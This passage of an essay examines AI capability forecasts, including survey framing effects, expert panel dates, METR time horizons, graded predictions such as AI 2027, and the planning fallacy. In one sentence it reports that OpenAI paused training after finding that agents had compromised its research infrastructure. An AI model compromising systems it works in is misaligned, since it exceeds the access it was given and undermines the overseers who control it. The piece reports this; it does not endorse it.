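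Curve fitting is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because a similar gap appears at the early end of the forecasts, where distant dates matter less. The forecasts reached a 10% chance in 2027 for every task and in 2037 for every occupation, 4 and 14 years after the survey. Differences between the people in the two groups are also an unlikely explanation, since the survey assigned these questions at random.

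Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and according to Portfolio it remained unexplained in the latest survey. 2047 and 2116 can't both be good estimates of when machines will surpass people at all work, and both may be bad. Considering the hardest occupations may have corrected an estimate that was too early or produced one that is too late. In the experiments on gifts and office tasks, researchers could check the estimates by timing the tasks, but here the event hasn't happened yet.

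### Single tasks that come after all tasks

Respondents gave much earlier dates for the narrow tasks. In 2023, they thought 33 of the 39 had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. These dates are consistent with the later ones because a single task can become feasible long before the last one does.

But some individual tasks and jobs got later dates than the milestone of AI being able to do every task. The average forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching that milestone within 24 years. VentureBeat reports 27 years for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The dates for AI doing the work of surgeons and AI researchers were also later than the date for every task, although people already do both jobs.

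The mathematical problem is the weakest of these examples, because machines could be better than every living mathematician and still fail to solve a problem that has defeated all of them. The dates for the two occupations are harder to dismiss, but they come from the group that was thinking about occupations, so they may reflect whatever made the date for all occupations later, including the missing instruction about disruption.

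AI research allows a closer comparison, because the survey covered both the occupation and some of the work in it. Respondents gave dates for fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further to improve it), replicating a published machine-learning study, and carrying out a new study and writing a paper good enough for a leading conference. All three dates came before the one for machines doing every task, while the date for automating the occupation of AI researcher came after it. Part of the difference may come from the stricter standard for the occupation, which requires a machine to do the whole job better and more cheaply than people, rather than produce one acceptable paper. The three tasks also leave out parts of the job, such as choosing which questions to study.

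Respondents seem to have judged "every task" as a single idea, without working out its date from the dates for individual tasks. Of 18 narrow tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, 15 had later dates in 2023, yet the date by which AI could do every task moved 14 years earlier. Respondents could believe that easy tasks will take longer than expected and the hardest ones less time, but this seems less likely.

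None of the AI Impacts surveys varied only how finely they divided a milestone. A survey could do so by asking everyone the question about every task, with the same instructions, but having a random half first give dates for a few of the tasks. Some people in that half would get easy tasks and others hard ones. If they answered the shared question with later dates than the other half did, whichever tasks they had considered, that would suggest an effect of division in general. If only the people given hard tasks did, the effect would come from the examples.

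### A fixed year or a fixed probability

The dates also depended on whether respondents were asked for years or probabilities. When Grace and colleagues fixed the probabilities and asked for years, the date by which AI had a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 17 years away, in 2040. When they fixed the years and asked for probabilities, it was 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both groups.

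This comparison is cleaner than the one between tasks and occupations because respondents were randomly allocated and both groups were asked about the same event, defined the same way. The first group's curve puts the chance that machines will surpass people at every task within 20 years above 50%, while the second group's puts it below 50%. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found later dates when they asked about fixed years.

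Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to surpass people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. Changing the question had a larger effect, moving the expected date by 17 years.

The two versions resemble the questions about reading time and pages read, which also produced contradictory answers. But the explanation for the reading results, that people judge small amounts as too large relative to big ones, doesn't work well here. That bias would lead people to assign too much probability to the shortest period and too little to the longest, so asking about fixed years should give earlier dates at the near end and later ones at the far end. Grace and colleagues instead found that asking about fixed years gave systematically later dates.

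One possible reason is that respondents who are asked when a milestone will have a 90% chance of having happened must suppose that it will become nearly certain at some point. Respondents who are asked for its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years don't have to suppose this, and if they feel unsure, a low probability for all three is an easy answer. No one has tested this explanation.

Another question in the survey is closer to asking how much work fits into a fixed time. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues extended that rate in a straight line and found that the median area would reach human level in 19 years. If people overstate how much happens in short periods, as the students did with pages, this figure will be too low, since the median respondent had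 worked in the area for only five years. Other problems make it too high. Most respondents had seen progress speed up, which a straight line ignores. The paper's formula also divides the years worked by the fraction covered, which counts from when the respondent started instead of from the survey. Someone who has seen a quarter of the distance covered in five years would get 20 years, when only 15 remain. Even a corrected figure would describe only a typical area, while the milestone requires AI to be able to do every task.

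*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects of this kind among the limitations of expert surveys. AI Impacts has kept all its versions of the questions for that reason. In *FAQ*, Grace explains that the team asks similar questions in several ways to see whether unimportant changes affect the answers, and recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. Combining the versions keeps one wording from determining the result but doesn't remove an error they share.

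### Why 2042 and 2050 don't measure the same thing

More recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

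The definitions behind the 2050 date and the 2042 date from AI Impacts differ on almost every point, so the two dates don't show that experts became more cautious between the end of 2024 and the spring of 2026.

| | AI Impacts, December 2024 | Forecasting panel, April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
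| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 |
| Cost | Cheaper than people | Up to five times the cost of people |
| What has to happen | Machines could do it | A commercial system does it, and most panelists agree |
| Meaning of the date | 50% chance by 2042 | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The panel's milestone is easier to reach in several ways. A system could meet it without being able to fold laundry or wire a house, and even if it cost more than the people it outperforms. All else equal, the panel's date should therefore be earlier than the date for the milestone that covers every task, but it is later.

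The condition makes the real difference larger than eight years. With an 80% chance that the event happens before 2100, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If it rises in a straight line between those dates, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

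Panelists also had to predict what other panelists would say. An expert who thinks AGI will exist by 2040, but most colleagues won't admit it until 2050, should answer 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording after critics on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a similar problem with an earlier report from the panel. The 2026 report also defines AGI inconsistently. A footnote says AGI must exceed "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

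The respondents differ as well. AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach who had published at certain venues, and 10% replied. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those venues. The institute's panel includes industry leaders, economists and policy researchers along with AI scientists.

When the milestone is defined more loosely, some researchers say it has already been reached. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, which puts the median answer at three to five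 years. The poll was small, and its respondents had seen nearly two more years of progress than those of the 2024 survey, so the looser definition isn't the only reason for the earlier date.

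## AI milestone forecasts compared with what happened

Nobody can check yet when machines will surpass people at all work, but many narrower AI forecasts now have outcomes. The experiments on tasks suggest three guesses about how such forecasts turn out:

- Near and small milestones arrive sooner than forecast, while distant milestones made up of many parts arrive later. This length guess extends the finding that people overestimate some short tasks and underestimate long ones.
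- Forecasters allow too much time for unfamiliar kinds of achievement and too little for routine engineering. This novelty guess rests on the paper rabbits, although the LEGO and castle experiments didn't show the effect.
- A milestone named in one phrase gets an earlier date than the same milestone listed in steps. This division guess comes from the experiments on unpacking and segmentation.

Many AI forecasts predict the score systems will reach by a fixed date, rather than how long they will take to reach a particular score. If forecasters expect the best score on a test to be 60% at the end of the year and it turns out to be 73%, they underestimated the score. But they overestimated the time needed to reach 60%, because some system got there before the year ended.

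### Forecasts that proved too slow

The oldest of these forecasts come from a 2022 tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the predictions. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

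| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups gave each of these four results less than an even chance, so their errors all went in the same direction. Events with a probability of 2.3% do sometimes happen, though, and the results aren't four separate surprises, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them.

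The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't cautious about all technology. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

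A later panel overestimated how long AI would take to improve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

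The jump was smaller than it looks, though. The problems change over time, and GPT-5.2 achieved its score on the set from the third quarter of 2025, so later sets may be harder. That set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four leading models at the time of the survey had solved one each and three different problems between them, according to a note under the Forecasting Research Institute's post.

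### Forecasts of the time horizon

Another forecast concerned METR's time horizon, which measures an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve that relates the system's chance of success to that length. With the logarithm of task length, the curve has the form

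probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where t is the time the expert needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h × 0.25^(1 ÷ b). If b is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. These hours describe the human work in the tasks, not the time the AI system takes or the wait until it reaches that level.

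In spring 2026, members of the same panel forecast the longest 80% horizon any system would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

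That figure passed the public's forecast with more than seven months to spare. The experts' forecast hasn't strictly failed, but it will prove too low unless the record grows by less than about a tenth after May. (The survey stayed open until 11 May, so some panelists may have seen the new figure before they answered.)

The forecasts match an outdated growth rate. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. A horizon of 1.5 hours in April would reach 3.2 hours by the end of December at the old rate, almost what the panel predicted, and 7.5 hours at the new one. The panelists may have had reason for caution, since the same post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

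Forecasters have also underestimated progress on a related measure, the time horizon for tasks that a system answers without writing out its reasoning. *Think Fast*, which used data up to April 2026, gave a median forecast that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's newest model between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. Even 8 minutes would exceed the forecast for 2028. The range is wide because the model can do nearly all of the tasks in the collection.

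### One year ahead

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people forecast AI results for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. The last column of the table divides the actual gain by the gain they expected, so a figure above 100% means AI reached the forecast score early.

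| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain as a share of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
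| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two predicted slower progress than occurred, and one predicted faster progress. Respondents may not have noticed how ambitious their forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was. In Epoch AI's own runs, all models together had solved 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to solve more than all of them combined to reach 88%.

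Some people who guessed low on Cybench doubted that companies would publish high scores, because such scores might suggest that their systems could carry out attacks. That is a mistake about when a result becomes public, not about how long the capability takes to develop. Others said the benchmark was hard but didn't extrapolate from the trend in its scores.

The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern about AI, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

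Forecasts for a single benchmark can err in both directions. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on MATH, but those answering a public Metaculus question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, overestimated it for one date. Their median forecast was 76.3%, and the result was 69.6%, which was lower than three quarters of the community's forecast distribution.

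In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, gave five easier achievements about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and five harder ones about 20% (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). When she checked her predictions in August, she judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

With those probabilities, she should expect five of the ten achievements by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if they arrive evenly over the year. By mid-August two had clearly happened: a general AI system had completed a Pokémon game, and several had solved every problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. A third, a simple story game made from a short prompt, had probably happened, and two more were unclear. The count alone doesn't support her judgment, which rests on how close the others seem and how far ahead mathematics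 was. She also relied heavily on two AI models to score the list.

### Forecasts that proved too fast

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI could automate AI research and then far surpass people within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the same team found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take 18.5 months, a log ratio of −0.19.

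The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted, but its annualized revenue was about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

Averages like these depend on the graders' choices. The 65% comes from averaging within categories first. A plain average of the 15 separate predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as one version of the forecast predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as shown on a graph the team had published, which contained an error.

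AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace, with Kokotajlo using about 75%, a log ratio of −0.12. This doesn't necessarily mean progress had caught up with the predictions, because the team had dropped some older ones, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. Other predictions had clearly failed, such as the consolidation of Chinese AI projects under the state.

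A list of graded predictions can also be built so that only one kind of error shows. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Of 69 such predictions made from 2018 to 2025, its editors counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. A prediction that something will happen within a year fails only if the event comes later or not at all. The tournament had the opposite limitation for Olympiad gold. Once forecasters had given a low probability to gold by 2025, its arrival by then could only show that they had expected it too late.

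The AI Impacts survey's forecasts for robotics and whole jobs can't yet be judged. Respondents estimated when a task would become feasible, not when anyone would do it, so the absence of laundry-folding robots on the forecast date wouldn't prove the forecast was too early. Most respondents also expected the automation of whole jobs, such as surgery, to become feasible well after 2026.

### When the forecaster does the work

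A forecast of one's own work is more like a thesis student's estimate than an expert panel's. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he believed the company would have an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported on 6 September that the company had met the goal by its own measurements. The log ratio is therefore about zero, whereas the planning fallacy would predict a late finish.

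OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In its published results, though, more than half of the successful tasks in the range that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and another AI system had judged which tasks succeeded. OpenAI also reports that agents in its research organization now run for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) notes that this figure measures how much work people hand over to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

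OpenAI set the goal, interpreted it and measured the result. By contrast, thesis students can't decide what counts as a thesis, and a coordinator recorded when the students handed theirs in. OpenAI could also put more people and computers onto the work if it fell behind. It met the goal even though it paused some of its training for two weeks over the summer after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. There is little evidence beyond OpenAI's own measurement, but it also suggests the company met the goal. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information before the deadline that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

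OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This goal will be a better test of the planning fallacy if OpenAI says beforehand what the system must do and lets someone else check whether it does.

### How the three guesses fare

The first half of the length guess holds for most of the surveys and tournaments, but not for *AI 2027*. Who makes the forecast seems to matter as much as the size of the milestone. The second half of the guess is untested, because no distant milestone with many parts has reached its forecast date.

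Novelty is hard to define for milestones, since each one is something no AI system has done before. If novelty means a new kind of achievement, an Olympiad gold medal was novel, and forecasters allowed too much time for it. But they also allowed too much time for very routine computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The routine software repairs in SWE-bench Verified were an exception and took longer than forecast. In the same survey, AI reached the milestone for very hard mathematics about when forecast. Outside AI, removing carbon dioxide from the air is a new kind of engineering, and forecasters expected far too much of it too soon.

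Testing the division guess requires dates for the same milestone in both forms, and none of the graded forecasts include both. The late dates for "every occupation" in the AI Impacts surveys fit the guess, but the two questions also differed in other ways.

Accounting for more factors can move a forecast date in either direction, as the AI Futures Project's revisions show. Its model of how fast AI could improve itself had left out the time needed to retrain a system whenever researchers find a better method. Adding that time slowed the predicted progress somewhat. One of the forecasters also allowed for bottlenecks he couldn't name, because he thought real research has more steps than any model of it. But Lifland moved his own forecast earlier after considering that AI could speed up chip design and production, which the model also omits.

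Detail can make a forecast more optimistic, as it did when Christmas shoppers made detailed plans. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027. The team's statistical model gave December 2028, and Lifland's median was 2030 because he added time for things the model might have missed. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Comparing these dates isn't a fair test of whether detail causes optimism, because a scenario describes one possible course of events and doesn't have to match its writers' medians.

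| Guess | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Near and small milestones arrive sooner than forecast | Supported for most surveys, contradicted for *AI 2027* | Olympiad gold, Cybench and OSWorld came early; SWE-bench Verified came late |
| Distant milestones with many parts arrive later | Untested | None has come due |
| Unfamiliar achievements get too much time | Supported in part | Olympiad gold came early, but FrontierMath came on time |
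| Routine engineering gets too little time | Contradicted in part | OSWorld came early, but SWE-bench Verified came late |
| A single phrase gets an earlier date than a list of steps | Untested | Nobody has compared the two for one milestone with the same instructions |

AI systems passed many of the tests in the table earlier than forecast, which fits the idea that people overestimate task durations. But the psychology of task estimates may not be the reason, since there are simpler explanations.

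### Did forecasters fail to extend the trend?

People often expect compounding growth to continue in a straight line. Suppose a capability stands at 1 today and doubles every year. One forecaster expects it to rise by 1 each year. Another knows that it compounds but thinks doubling takes two years. The table shows how long each expects it to take to reach a given level.

| Level | Actual time | Straight-line forecast | Slow-doubling forecast |
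|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year (log ratio 0) | 2 years (+0.30) |
| 8 | 3 years | 7 years (+0.37) | 6 years (+0.30) |
| 64 | 6 years | 63 years (+1.02) | 12 years (+0.30) |

Neither forecaster produces the pattern in the length guess. The straight-line forecaster overestimates the time to distant milestones the most, and the other overestimates the time to every milestone by the same factor. If distant milestones arrive late, as in the length guess, some other error must outweigh this overestimation.

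Some evidence suggests that people neglect trends. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But that result covers all the resolved questions, many of which concerned things that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen. Combining the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median forecast still didn't clearly beat the rule.

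In several cases, extending the past trend would still have produced too low a forecast, because growth sped up. Many respondents to the 2025 survey expected AI companies' revenue to grow two- to threefold. Epoch AI calculates that threefold growth from an up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion. The companies made $30.4 billion, 4.8 times the starting figure. The *Think Fast* forecast was based on seven years of data but fell behind actual progress within months. A forecaster who assumed the old threefold growth in time horizons when the true rate was tenfold would overestimate the time to reach any given horizon by a factor of 2.1.

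### Are the tests easier than the work?

Most of the small, near-term milestones are benchmarks, which suit AI systems because the tasks are short, the instructions are complete, and a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems give quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. A laboratory can also train its systems for a known test.

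Planned Obsolescence's list helps separate a task's size from how easy it is to check. Cotra gave an 80% chance that an AI system could organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, a small job involving invitations, a cake and a few dietary restrictions. By August she still couldn't tell whether any system had done it. She gave only a 20% chance that AI could produce a publishable paper in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI systems had answered more than a dozen open questions with software-verified proofs or counterexamples, though they might not have been able to write the papers. They were still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

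In this comparison, ease of automatic checking predicted progress better than task size did. Cotra says she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI systems. The early arrival of benchmark scores may therefore be a poor guide to milestones that consist of whole jobs, even near-term ones.

Revenue is the main evidence against this explanation. Customers pay for work that isn't part of any benchmark, and revenue exceeded the 2025 survey's forecast by more than any test score did. But revenue also grows when companies raise prices or win customers for reasons other than better systems, so it measures what AI can do only indirectly.

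### The forecasts that haven't come due

Long-range forecasts can look too slow just because the milestones that arrive early are counted first. If forecasters expect ten milestones in 2030 and three have happened by 2026, all three count as overestimates of time. The other seven may arrive in 2035, but nobody can record them as late until after 2030. The programming score that experts expected in 2030 and the horizon that *Think Fast* forecast for 2028 are early arrivals of this kind. Sorting forecasts by outcome distorts the record here, as it did for software tasks.

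The remedy is to look at all forecasts for a given year, including the ones that failed, once that year has passed. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert also expects AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

So far, we can't use people's accuracy on near milestones to judge whom to believe about distant ones. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions was unrelated to their beliefs about risks later in the century. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

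Forecasters' revisions don't settle whether their timelines are too long or too short either. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) describes how Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts for general AI to later dates during 2025 and then to earlier ones in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that within three months Kokotajlo moved one median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. That forecast was for when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. Such revisions show how the forecasters interpreted recent events, but the old and new dates could still both be too early or both too late.

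### Forecasting other people's research

The memory-bias account hardly applies to most AI forecasters, because they have never built a leading model themselves and so have no memory of how long the work took. They can instead look up when companies released particular models and what scores those models achieved. The recorded dates let them calculate how long something took without having to remember how long it felt.

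Forecasters can also start from a wrong figure, but in a fast-moving field that figure is likely to be out of date, which leads them to overestimate how much progress is still needed and allow too much time. People who remember past tasks as shorter than they were allow too little. In the 2025 survey, the starting figure for revenue was $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, although the companies' combined revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by December. Some respondents also started from a SWE-bench Verified score of 55% when the record had already reached 71.7%.

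The memory-bias account might apply to laboratory staff, who could misremember how long their last training run or evaluation took. But companies keep logs of computer time, and a target like OpenAI's depends on many people's work. To test the account, a researcher would have to ask staff first how long earlier projects took, and then how long they expect the next one to take.

Tasks and AI milestones also differ in how the pace of work changes, which has nothing to do with memory. A student writes a thesis alone at a roughly steady rate, whereas the money and computing power that go into AI research have grown from year to year. Suppose a milestone needs 8 units of work, and laboratories do 1 unit in the first year, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth. They reach it after about 3.1 years. A forecaster who expects only 4 units of work, at a steady 1 a year, predicts 4 years.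 This forecaster makes the classic planning error of underestimating the work, here by half, but still predicts too late a date.

AI milestones can also come later than forecast if spending stalls or someone halts the work. The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a milestone that is late because governments slowed development won't count against them. An ordinary prediction, such as a student's promise to finish a thesis by June, has no such condition and fails whatever causes the delay. Assuming the fastest feasible pace excludes many of the delays that the planning fallacy is about.

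Judgments of task duration directly affect AI forecasts in one place, the time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only 5 have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. If those estimates are 50% too long, tasks rated at 12 hours really take people 8, and a system that can do them will seem to reach a 12-hour milestone before it has. If the estimates are too short, the system will seem to reach the milestone later than it did.
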